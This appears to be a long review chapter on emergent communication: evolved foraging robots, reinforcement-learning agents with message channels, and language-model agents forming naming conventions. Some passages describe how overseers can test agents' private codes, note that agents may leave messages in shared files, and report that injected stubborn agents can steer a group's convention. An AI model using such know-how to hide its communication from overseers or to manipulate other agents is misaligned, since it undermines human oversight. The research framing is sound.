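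Emitting light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot whose light led others to the food could therefore end up eating less.

Each genome set the strength of 30 connections between a robot's sensors and its light and tracks. Some determined when the light went on, and others how the robot moved when it saw blue. The strengths all started at random values, so the first robots could neither forage nor signal.

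Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of 100 colonies, each with ten robots, for 500 generations. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated. The parents of each new generation were either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times with working lights and, as a control, 20 times with the lights disabled. Robots in all four combinations became good foragers even without the lights, so better foraging alone would not have shown that communication had evolved.

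Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, suggests why relatedness matters. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by *c* and raises others' fitness by a total of *b* can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness. Suppose that a robot at the food loses 10 points by lighting up, and the others in its colony gain a total of 30 by joining it. If they are all genetically identical, *r* is 1 and their shared genome gains a net 20 points. If they are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the 30 points go to competing genomes. Selecting whole colonies also favors sharing, because every member of a winning colony becomes a parent, however the food was divided.

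The results fit this reasoning.

| | Parents chosen by colony | Parents chosen individually |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Better with lights than without; no late change of code | Better with lights; late change of code in 3 of 20 runs |
| Unrelated robots | Better with lights; late change of code in 1 of 20 runs | Worse with lights |

According to Mitri, working lights improved performance by 7.1% to 16.7% in the combinations that benefited. Unrelated robots selected individually did 4.7% worse with working lights than with their lights disabled.

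To find out how the robots used their lights, Floreano and colleagues measured signaling and listening separately. The signaling score was how often a robot lit up at the food minus how often it lit up at the poison. For the listening score, they placed a robot half a meter from a stationary lit one and recorded whether it moved closer or farther away. Where robots lit up at the food, they tended to approach blue light, and where they lit up at the poison, they tended to avoid it.

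Both codes evolved when the robots in a colony were identical and selection acted on whole colonies. In 12 of the 20 runs the robots signaled food, and in the other eight they signaled poison. The food code was clearly better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0. A robot can keep signaling for as long as it eats, and its blue light remains visible when a crowd of robots hides the food's red glow. Yet none of the eight poison-signaling populations switched to the food code during the last 200 generations.

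The populations were stuck because the way robots signaled and the way they responded had to change together. If robots that avoid blue light began to light up at the food, they would drive each other away from it. If they began to approach blue light while others still lit up at the poison, they would drive into the poison. Either change alone lowers the score, so selection removes it before the matching change can appear. A working signal can therefore keep a better one from evolving, much as a player in Lewis's game does worse by abandoning a signaling system alone.

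The more the robots used a code, the more likely they seem to have been to keep it, because a population that rarely uses its code loses less by abandoning it. In the poison-signaling populations that never changed, robots lit up 82.3% of the time they were at the poison. In the two other combinations that benefited from lights, the figures were 18.3% and 24.0%, and four populations switched from poison signals to food signals late in the experiment.

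### Why the robots never quite hid the food

Unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up away from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of those runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called the signals deceptive and suggested that they drew competitors away from the food. But if the lights were misleading, selection should have favored robots that ignored them.

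In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first gave the robots no control over their blue lights, each of which was on at random half of the time. As the robots became better at finding the food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, making it the bluest place in the arena. The light was a cue, since it had not evolved to inform other robots. After generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to it.

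When the robots' own genomes controlled the lights, the experiment began in the same way. Mitri and colleagues measured how well blue light pointed to the food by dividing a robot's view into four quarters and ranking them by brightness. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of time that the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, then

*I* = (*H*max − *H*)/*H*max, with *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

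*H* is the uncertainty about where the food is, and *H*max is its value when all four quarters are equally likely. *I* is 0 if the light is useless as a guide and 1 if it is perfect. *I* peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, the value it would have if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

This was enough to crowd the food, and selection began to favor robots that stayed dark while they ate. By about generation 50, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere. The information carried by the light fell sharply but did not reach zero within 500 generations.

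The rate at which robots lit up at the food stopped falling once hiding the food brought little advantage. When blue light is a good guide to food, other robots follow it, and a robot that lights up there soon has to compete for its place. As fewer robots lit up at the food, blue light became a poorer guide and the others responded to it less, so lighting up attracted less competition. Selection against it weakened, while mutation kept producing robots that did it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were there.

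The direct evidence for this feedback is modest. Selection against lighting up was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through some runs. Robots then lit up at the food a third less often, but the light remained just as informative because more robots were at the food.

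Crowding also helps explain the apparent deception. Each robot was less likely to be lit at the food than elsewhere, but so many robots gathered there that the arena's blue light overall was still a weak sign of food, and following it made sense. In her thesis, Mitri therefore describes the robots as concealing information, not as deceiving each other.

Her explanation for why working lights lowered performance is less complete. She points to the roughly 2.3% of robots that were extremely attracted or averse to blue light and scored almost nothing. By her figures, they would lower the average by only about 2%, less than half the 4.7% loss in the earlier comparison.

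Mitri then tested degrees of relatedness between the two extremes, using groups of eight and individual selection throughout. She mixed identical and different robots so that a given share of the pairs in a group were identical. Six copies and two unrelated robots, for example, give 15 identical pairs out of 28, or a relatedness of 0.54. Across five levels from 0 to 1, both performance and the reliability of the blue light rose with relatedness, though performance did not improve between 0.75 and 1. In a control with robots that could not see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on performance, so the improvement came from communication, not from another benefit of living among copies.

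The total amount of signaling did not differ significantly between the five levels of relatedness, but closely related robots lit up more at the food and less elsewhere. Counting flashes alone therefore could not distinguish groups that revealed the food's location from groups that concealed it.

### A signal made from movement

Researchers had supplied the calls and blue lights as channels with no other use. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) raised the objection to such models that Blythe and Scott-Phillips later made. He wanted signals to be able to develop from other behavior, so he gave his simulated robots only two wheels and eight sensors that detected objects within about five centimeters.

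Two robots started close together and had ten seconds to move their midpoint 25 centimeters without colliding or losing track of each other. Both received the same score. They did best if one led and the other followed, but nothing marked either as the leader, and because they were round, neither could sense which way the other was facing.

Robots that solved the task evolved in 27 of 30 runs. Quinn analyzed one run closely. Both robots begin by turning on the spot. The first to face its partner drives up very close and jitters back and forth. When the partner has finished turning, it backs away, and the first robot follows. A robot that completes its turn without having sensed anything very close drives up to its partner instead. Getting close early therefore works as a signal for the other robot to lead. Quinn found that the robots' neural network makes a robot back away when a side sensor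 stays near its maximum for three steps in a row.

The signal grew out of behaviors that had nothing to do with communication. For the first 50 generations, successful robots drove straight ahead, which moved their midpoint but soon separated them. Over the next 50, they evolved to stop or turn when something was near. Robots that met head-on now got stuck, edging forward and backing off. By generation 110, some robots reversed after another had been close for a while. The other robot no longer had an obstacle in front of it, so it drove forward as it always had and ended up following.

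At that stage, closeness was a cue. A robot came close because it was driving straight and avoiding a crash, and its partner had evolved a useful reaction to its approach. After that, robots that were better at triggering the reaction scored higher. They began to circle or spin when they sensed nothing, which made close encounters more likely. Until about generation 370, the population contained two types, one that could lead and one that could only follow, and pairs of the same type stayed stuck. The full behavior described above took roughly another thousand generations to develop.

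In *The origins of communication revisited* (2011), Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated Quinn's experiment with different sensors and with simple if-then rules instead of neural networks. Very similar behavior evolved, so it does not depend on the details of Quinn's robots. But they doubted that it was communication. They compared it to a driver who keeps circling the block until a passenger comes out. The passenger can learn to go outside when the car passes, which coordinates the two, but the driver has not signaled as he would by honking. They would have counted the movement as a true signal if it had become exaggerated over the generations, as bared teeth became a threat. They added sensor noise and a little memory to encourage this. In a few runs the back-and-forth movement grew from one step to two, but there was no general trend, and those runs were not among the best. They concluded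 that the behavior of Quinn's robots is at best a borderline case of communication.

That standard is stricter than the definition of a signal used so far, which requires only that selection kept the act because of its effect on the receiver. Quinn's history of the run supports the view that the approach behavior meets this definition, since it developed after the reaction it triggers. But that history is a reconstruction, and a clean test would be difficult. Floreano and colleagues could disable the blue lights and leave the rest of the robot intact. In Quinn's robots, the sensor that receives the signal is also used to avoid collisions, so switching off the channel would also disable the robot's ordinary behavior.

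In *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, Marocco and Nolfi (2006) likewise found that robots evolved for a collective navigation task developed signals that built on behaviors they had acquired earlier.

### From evolved robots to agents trained in other ways

These experiments show that scoring agents only on food or movement can be enough to produce signals, even when the agents have a few dozen adjustable connections. *Evolution of Signalling in a Group of Robots* reports a similar result for robots that had to categorize their environment. Training still influenced the signals, because selection kept lights that raised the score by leading identical robots to food. Selection can favor signals even without a score. In the simulated world of *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, agents reproduce when two of them come close, so a signal that helps them meet can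 spread.

Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever raises a score, so some of the same conditions probably matter there. A reward shared by a team resembles selection of whole colonies, and separate rewards for competitors resemble individual selection. The resemblance is weaker in how a signal and its response come to match. In a colony of identical robots, one mutation changes all ten at once, and a single genome contains both the signal and the response. Agents that learn separately must each adjust to partners that are also changing. A team whose agents all run the same network is closer to the colony of identical robots.

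The numbers from these experiments don't transfer to other kinds of agents either. One run of Floreano and colleagues' experiment involved 500 generations of 100 colonies, each tested in ten one-minute trials, or almost a year of simulated foraging. We can't use that total to estimate how many training steps another kind of agent would need. The outcome can also depend on seemingly technical choices. Reggia and colleagues made alarm calls go from nearly universal to rare just by changing how many candidates competed to become parents.

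Relatedness is harder to apply to AI models. In robots that learn from one another, shared information can take the place of shared genes. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, such robots can give up some of their own chances of survival to help those they exchange information with. Whether copies of one AI model are related in a comparable way depends on what each copy's training and instructions lead it to pursue.

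Language-model agents differ most from the robots in what they can work out before acting. The robots with the poison code were stuck with it because none could propose a new code and wait for the others to adopt it. Agents that share a language could do that, at least in principle, so they may be less likely to stay stuck with an inferior code. They can also infer that others may read a shared file, and leave messages there before anyone has responded. Experiments on robots that react only to what their sensors detect don't show how often language-model agents will do this.

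## Message channels in reinforcement learning, used and unused

Since about 2016, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train small groups of neural networks on tasks that are easier with communication. They give the networks a channel for messages but reward them only for how well they do the task. The networks often don't use the channel, even when a simple code would greatly increase their reward.

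### Why a useful channel stays idle

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns not to send it again.

In a small example, agent 1 sees a digit, 0 or 1, and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees the bit and a digit of its own, then chooses action 1 or action 2. Both agents earn 1 if the two digits and the action's number add up to an even number, and lose 1 if the total is odd. If agent 2 knows agent 1's digit, it can succeed every time. Otherwise it succeeds half the time, so either action earns 0 on average.

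Suppose the message matches the sender's digit with probability ½ + ε, and the receiver acts as if the message were true with probability ½ + δ. The average reward is then

4εδ.

The sender gains from more reliable messages only in proportion to δ, and the receiver gains from trusting them only in proportion to ε. If both are zero, neither agent has anything to learn from. If both are 0.01, a true message earns 0.02 on average and a false one loses 0.02, while each round brings a gain or loss of 1. The sampling error takes about 2,500 rounds to shrink to 0.02, and by then the receiver may have changed.

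A message channel can come into use even when the learning signal is weak. In the urn game with two equally likely states, small biases in how the agents use messages always grow into a code. In other tasks, though, an unused channel can be stable. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains that if one act is clearly best without messages, the listener should ignore messages that are only slightly informative.

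Suppose a treasure is on the left 60% of the time, and the speaker's messages are correct 55% of the time. After the message "right", the chance that the treasure is on the right rises from 40% to only 45%, so the listener should still go left. The messages can change the listener's best choice only when they are correct more than 60% of the time, so the speaker gets no extra reward for improving them until they pass that level.

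Engineers often add a small reward for unpredictable behavior so that agents keep trying new things. When this reward also applies to messages, it pushes the agent sending them back toward random symbols.

### Ways to get agents to use the channel

Foerster and colleagues compared two training methods. In the simpler one, each agent learns by trial and error from the team's reward. The other replaces the one-bit message during training with a direct numerical connection from the sender's network to the receiver's. When the receiver makes an error, the training procedure calculates how a slightly different message would have reduced it, called a gradient, and adjusts the sender's parameters accordingly. After training, the agents send single bits again.

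Gradients help in the digit example because they depend on what the receiver saw and did. The sender's rewards average out to 0 whichever bit it sends, but the gradients from different rounds don't cancel out as the rewards do.

One test used a riddle about prisoners. Each day a randomly chosen prisoner enters a room with a light switch and can flip it or leave it alone. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has now visited the room, and the group gets a reward of 1 if this is true and -1 if it is false. With three prisoners, every version of the training found an optimal strategy within 5,000 attempts. With four, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents that had no switch to communicate through. In another task, two agents had to tell each other a digit from 0 to 9, one bit at a time. Agents that learned by trial and error failed, while agents trained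 with gradients developed a binary code.

Performance also improved when all the agents used copies of one network, which learned from everyone's experience. As in a colony of identical robots, any change to the network then affects both how agents send messages and how they interpret them. Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents goes further and effectively treats them as a single entity. The resulting code is also hard to call untrained, since the procedure calculates how each message should change to get a better response.

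In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing other agents. Their method compares what a second agent does with what it would probably have done if the first agent had acted differently. The larger the difference, the larger the first agent's reward, whether or not the change benefits either agent. According to Lowe and colleagues, agents with this reward performed better in several settings.

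Eccles and colleagues tested a reward for influential messages in two tasks and found no significant benefit. For one task, they suggest the reward failed because a speaker can maximize its influence over the listener's actions with messages unrelated to its own observations. Researchers are still looking for general-purpose rewards of this kind. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes agents that seek control over their own future states instead of influence over others.

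Eccles and colleagues got better results by adding a separate reward for each half of communication. For positive signaling, they rewarded the speaker for using a wide variety of messages overall but choosing less randomly in any given situation. For positive listening, they rewarded the listener for acting differently from how it would have acted without the messages. Neither reward specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of earning them are useless for the task. The rewards are meant to make one side's behavior regular enough for the other to learn from.

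In the first task, the speaker and listener each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, a treasure lay at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent could easily find it but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which agents scored clearly better than they could without a channel.

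| Added pressure | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| On the speaker | 98% | 84% |
| On the listener | 88% | 64% |
| On both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could have gained by using the channel better. Pressure on the listener raised the speaker's potential gain first and the listener's later. Pressure on the speaker reversed this order. This is good evidence that each agent had little to gain from learning to use the channel until the other used it better.

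Without messages, no answer is clearly best, because about ten sums are equally likely whatever digit the listener sees. Even a slightly informative message should therefore help. The 50 failures without added pressure probably happened because the learning signal was too weak to follow, not because the listeners were right to ignore poor messages.

The 28% in Treasure Hunt also matters because those agents started using the channel with only the task reward. But agents that used the channel often developed a poor code. In a typical run with both pressures, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. When it sent the symbol for that tunnel, the treasure was there about 75% of the time. The other agent did respond to the symbol. When the researchers replaced the finder's messages with a constant stream of it, the other agent came close to the bottom of the tunnel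 after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

Later methods did not entirely solve the problem. Karten, Kailas and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* that agents still often learn messages that carry little or no information.

### Messages that track actions but have no effect

A channel that agents use often can be as useless as one they never use. Lowe and colleagues showed this with matrix games, in which two agents act at the same time and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other a symbol without penalty. Both could see the payoffs and the messages. Their interests partly agreed and partly conflicted.

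When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate in any game the researchers tried. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Messages could help them choose, but when a situation keeps repeating, a convention can make messages unnecessary. The agents settled on one event and earned 1.5 on average, which is what pairs earn if they always go out together.

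Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, so that the agents could no longer rely on a fixed choice. This time an agent's messages became informative about its next act. The researchers measured this with a score called speaker consistency, which is 0 if messages and acts are unrelated. They also trained agents while replacing every message with random symbols before it reached the other agent.

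| Training setup | 2 acts each | 4 acts each | 8 acts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for acts and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were about as consistent when nobody could receive them as in the normal setup. The agents also earned practically the same reward. When each agent had two acts, they earned 1.43 in the normal setup and 1.42 with random symbols. So the messages did not become informative because they were useful to a receiver.

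The last two rows of the table suggest the cause. A neural network processes its input in layers, each computing new numbers from those in the previous layer. These agents used the same layers to choose acts and messages, except for the final step. To choose acts well, the network had to produce different numbers in its last shared layer for different acts. Those differences carried over into the messages.

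A simplified example shows how this can happen without any learning about messages. Suppose the last shared layer is a single number, which is +1 before act 1 and −1 before act 2. The message output multiplies this number by random initial weights, say 0.7 for symbol A and −0.3 for symbol B, to give each symbol a score. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities then makes the agent send A 73% of the time before act 1 and 27% of the time before act 2. An observer comparing messages with acts would find a meaningful code.

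The receivers had little to gain from using the messages, because they could already see both agents' payoffs. A separate network trained to predict the partner's action did about as well without the message as with it.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that this failure can occur whenever actions and messages share network layers, a usual design in reinforcement learning, though they do not claim that this exact failure is common. They found it again in agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

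### How to test whether anyone is listening

The better test is to hold the game and everything else the receiver sees fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and measure how the probabilities of the receiver's acts change. Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication. It was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89% of the games they tested where each player had two possible acts, and in 99.9% of those where each had eight.

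Counting how often a sender's message and a receiver's act occur together can fail to detect that the receiver is using the messages. Suppose agent 1 always truthfully announces its next act, and agent 2 always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which change every round. Over many rounds, agent 2 answers each announcement with each of its two acts equally often, so the counts show no relationship even though agent 2 depends on every message.

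Switching the channel off after training can mislead in the other direction. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so a receiver that suddenly gets only zeros may fail even if the messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend instead training a second group of agents from scratch without a channel and comparing the rewards. A higher reward with the channel is strong evidence of communication, but an equal reward doesn't rule it out, because the second group may have found a convention that works just as well.

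In its simple form, the substitution test measures only the effect on the receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that the receiver stores and uses ten steps later. Measuring longer effects requires sampling messages and following the receiver for some time afterwards.

### When agents have rival interests

Foerster's and Eccles's agents always shared one reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents to negotiate how to split a set of goods. The agents could send proposals, whose meaning came from the rules of the game, and symbols that had no meaning at the start. The symbols were cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that don't directly affect the payoffs.

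Selfish agents learned to use the proposals to reach fair deals but could not use the symbols effectively. Prosocial agents, which were also rewarded for their partner's share, used the symbols to find an optimal way of negotiating. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that language needs cooperation to emerge. The 2020 review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions similar negative results from 2019 for cheap talk among selfish agents in social dilemmas, where each agent can gain by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off.

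That conclusion is stronger than theory supports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, agents whose interests differ moderately can communicate, but they can also remain stuck in babbling. A failure to learn to communicate therefore doesn't show that communication was impossible. Negotiation is also difficult for a selfish learner. Revealing which goods it wants most can help both sides find a good split, but the other side also learns how much to demand in return.

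In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues trained a sender and a receiver in a game, varying how far apart the two agents' goals were to cover the range between partners and opponents. The agents communicated less as competition increased, but standard methods were enough for partial rivals to learn to communicate. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a larger bias leaves room for fewer distinct messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerged only if both sides benefited from it. Selfish agents also communicated in that game after a small change to it.

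The selfish negotiators successfully exchanged proposals, which had a fixed meaning, so their rivalry did not prevent all communication. They failed when they had to invent a code while dealing with a rival. Agents that already share a language only have to deal with the rival.

Eccles and colleagues warn that their two pressures to communicate could also harm agents whose interests differ, because an agent that reveals what it sees or reacts to every message is easier for rivals to exploit.

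### Agents with no supplied channel

In Grupen and colleagues' pursuit game, three pursuers had to catch an evader that always ran for the largest gap. The pursuers could see each other but not send messages. They earned 50 for a capture and lost 0.1 for each step without one, so agents that started out acting randomly almost never got a positive reward.

To get the pursuers started, Grupen and colleagues first made them faster than the evader and had them run straight at it. They then gradually reduced the pursuers' speed. Without both of these aids, the pursuers failed to learn. The resulting behavior was untrained only in a limited sense, because the researchers rewarded only captures but designed a careful sequence of lessons around them.

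The best evidence that the pursuers used each other's positions comes from a team that was trained the same way but couldn't see teammates. Its members developed fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left. This worked when they were about as fast as the evader, but failed when they moved at 80% of its speed or less. Pursuers that could see each other still succeeded at half the evader's speed. This is the comparison Lowe and colleagues recommend, with the source of information missing from the start of training.

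Grupen and colleagues measure how much the pursuers informed each other, but their figure of 0.375 bits per time step is weaker evidence. It comes from counting how often one pursuer's move and a teammate's next move occur together. This measure also rose slightly for a team of simple pursuers that ignored each other. At low speeds, these pursuers happened to form triangles around the evader, and their moves looked coordinated because all three were reacting to the same target. This effect, which the researchers call phantom coordination, was small in that team, but we don't know how much it added to the figure for the trained pursuers.

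A more direct test would be to change what an agent believes about its teammates. Grupen (2023) develops such a method in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. The agents' networks estimate concepts that people can understand, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then use those estimates to choose actions. Overwriting the estimates about teammates reduces the performance of agents that depend on those estimates, which distinguishes coordinated teams from agents that merely act side by side.

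Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared supplied messages with visible movement in *From Grunts to Grammar*. Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid containing two items with different scores. Each agent could see only the cells next to it and learned the score of only one item. To succeed, both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested the agents on cases where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess the answer from what it saw. Agents that could send messages but not see each other succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 60% for agents that could only see each other and 40% for agents that could do neither. The researchers interpret the 60% result as implicit communication. But some of the improvement over 40% may reflect timing, since agents that see each other can more easily pick up an item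 together, even if their movements reveal nothing about the scores.

### Understanding a partner but not oneself

The agents that could send messages in this experiment also show that the failures of 2016 and 2019 were not inevitable. They learned separately, with no shared parameters and no gradients passing between them, and received no reward for their messages. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols. Trained pairs succeeded in 98.7% of games. The small world, the few symbols, the clear reward at the end of each game and a newer learning algorithm may all have helped, but the experiment did not separate these factors.

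When an agent was paired with an exact copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%. The agent had learned to interpret its partner's messages but not the ones it sent, because it had never needed to interpret those.

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) examined this in a simpler setting, a signaling game with two states and two acts. Each agent learned by keeping a running total of the rewards from each use of a signal. The agents took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw the state but not the receiver's act, and neither agent knew in advance which act each state required.

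Suppose a red light requires opening a switch and a green light requires closing it. Agent A sends "ba" when it sees red, and agent B responds to "ba" by opening the switch. But when B is the sender, it uses "ba" for green, and A responds by closing the switch. Both agents always earn the full reward, even though A would wrongly close the switch if it received its own "ba" for red. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding.

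In 1,000 runs of the experiment, every pair of agents learned to coordinate perfectly. In about 40% of the runs, the two agents almost never interpreted signals in the same way, and in another 40% they almost always did, but the reward was the same in both cases.

The difference appeared when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, because many pairs with opposite readings could not adapt. Three agents that had all interacted from the beginning reached 0.99, interpreted signals the same way 98% of the time, and adapted to a fourth agent.

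The reason is that B has to understand both A and C. If B reads each signal in only one way, A and C must use the signals alike. A also has to understand C, so A must read signals the way C uses them, which is how A uses them too. If A and C never interact, A can again use and read signals in opposite ways. This happened when the researchers kept two of the three agents apart. Adding more agents wasn't enough to prevent it. A group of four had the same problem when it was split into two halves and each agent interacted only with agents in the other half.

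Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' neural networks behaved similarly. In groups of three that all interacted, agents succeeded with copies of themselves 94.4% of the time, although they had never practiced this. By the same logic, each agent in a ring with an odd number of agents should have to learn to understand its own signals. But when 15 agents in a ring trained only with their two neighbors, and never with copies of themselves, they learned to understand their neighbors' language without using it themselves. This is probably because a neural network can learn to understand several dialects, so its partners don't have to use the same one.

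Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues could also recover items' scores, positions and times of appearance from the messages, which establishes positive signaling. The higher success rate with a channel indicates that the receivers used at least some of the information, but they may not have used every detail that an outside program can extract.

### What carries over from small networks

The failure rates in these experiments don't transfer to language-model agents, which don't have to learn what the symbols mean while learning the task. If such agents ignore a channel, it is more likely because the messages add nothing to what they know, or because using the channel isn't worth the effort.

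Training conditions may matter more. Foerster and colleagues' agents learned more easily when they shared a network, and instances of one language model usually share all their parameters. Training several instances together on a common reward therefore creates some of the conditions that helped small networks develop a code. Once the parameters are fixed, the instances can learn only in context.

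The testing methods carry over best to language model agents, because they don't depend on how the agents work inside. An investigator can edit or remove a message in a log, rerun the receiving agent from that point, and see whether its behavior changes. Language models can respond differently to the same text, so this takes repeated runs with and without the change. The result is still more informative than a correlation between messages and actions, because a language model produces both with the same network, and a message could match what its sender does next even if no other agent ever uses it.

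A second useful test is to replace one agent's partner. Two agents that work well together may have a code that a third agent can't use, or they may use the same mark to mean different things. An overseer who has worked out what a mark means when one agent writes it should therefore also check what it means when the other does.

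## Shared words and codes among language-model agents

Language-model agents already share English, so unlike small networks trained from scratch, they don't have to give their symbols a meaning first. They can also reread earlier messages, and copies of one model probably have similar expectations about what the others will do. An account of their shared codes has to explain why they would depart from ordinary English and how they would all come to do so in the same way.

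English is itself a convention, and an agent that abandons it alone will usually confuse its partner. Agents can avoid this by explaining a new term in old ones, but the explanation takes effort and the new term may still cause mistakes. Suppose that an abbreviation saves *w* words per use and that each word costs *c*. The abbreviation also adds a chance *q* of a misreading, which costs *m*, and explaining it in the first place costs *e*. After *k* uses, it has more than paid for itself if

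*k*(*cw* − *qm*) > *e*.

Suppose an abbreviation saves six words per use, but one use in ten leads to a misreading as bad as writing 20 extra words. Each use then saves four words on average, which makes up for a 24-word explanation by the sixth use. If a misreading is as bad as writing 100 extra words, each use loses four words on average, and the agents should keep to plain English however often they repeat themselves.

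### How a group settles on one name

Even when a new term is worth having, a group still has to agree on one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game. In each interaction, two agents drawn at random each chose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and there was no reward for agreement across the whole group. The names were single letters, and in the main experiments 24 agents chose from ten of them. Each agent's prompt showed its last five interactions, including its partners' choices, but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

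Ashery and colleagues tested groups of agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models. Agents choosing at random from ten letters would match one time in ten, but by population round 15 (a count adjusted for group size), groups running every model except the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat, had each settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents took about as many population rounds to agree as groups of 24. Agents also reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters.

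The game shows that agents can come to share a convention, but not that they can use one to tell each other something, because the letters don't refer to anything. Ashery and colleagues also gave the agents the list of options and told them to maximize their points given how their partner behaved, but didn't tell them which letter to choose or how to use the history. All the learning took place in context.

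When Llama-3.1 agents chose between two letters, Q and M, they kept the same letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If every agent always followed this rule, two agents that failed to match would merely swap letters. The number of agents using each letter would never change, and the group could not agree. Agreement therefore depends on exceptions to the rule, some of which appear once agents have a longer history to consider. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

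These small differences favor M. In their first interaction, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. By the third, the average across the eight most likely histories was 56.3%. Each agent that uses M also makes others more likely to succeed with M and keep it, so the group tends to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and found it in all four models when the agents chose between two letters. With ten letters, groups were also more likely to settle on some than others, though Claude and Llama-2 agents had shown no significant preference at the start. The evidence on which letters those two models favor is thinner because it comes from only 27 and 20 runs.

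A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss this kind of bias, but a tester can sometimes find it without a whole group by giving a single agent different histories. The figures for Q and M come from tests of this kind. With two letters and a memory of five interactions, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories, which is few enough to check, but with ten letters there are ten billion.

The outcome can also depend on the number of agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes later work in which changing the size of a group strengthened a bias, created one, or reversed the preference that individual agents had shown. He also recalls a 2015 experiment in which he and Damon Centola paired people to name the same face. One name became dominant when anyone could meet anyone, but different names could persist in different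 parts of the network when each person could meet only certain others. Ashery and colleagues paired their agents at random, so their results are little guide to how agents behave in separate teams with a few contacts between them.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only successes with one letter, and added agents that always chose the other. The whole group switched to the newcomers' letter only when the number of newcomers exceeded a certain threshold.

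The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A letter that tended to win when agents started without memories was also harder to replace. Groups of Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, so a convention can be unstable even when everyone agrees on it. Earlier experiments with people pointed to a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical models to between 10% and 40%.

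The lowest figure, 2%, was a single agent in a group of 48. It comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and Ashery and colleagues gave those agents a memory of only three interactions, compared with five for the other models. Three meetings with the stubborn agent would fill that memory. The range from 2% to 67% therefore reflects differences in the setup as well as in the models. Still, the range gives little reason to assume that a fixed share of agents, such as a quarter, must defect before a group's convention changes. Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by injecting text that steers a group toward a particular norm.

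### Agreement without any messages

When the list contained all 26 letters, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A in their first interaction, before they knew anything about their partners.

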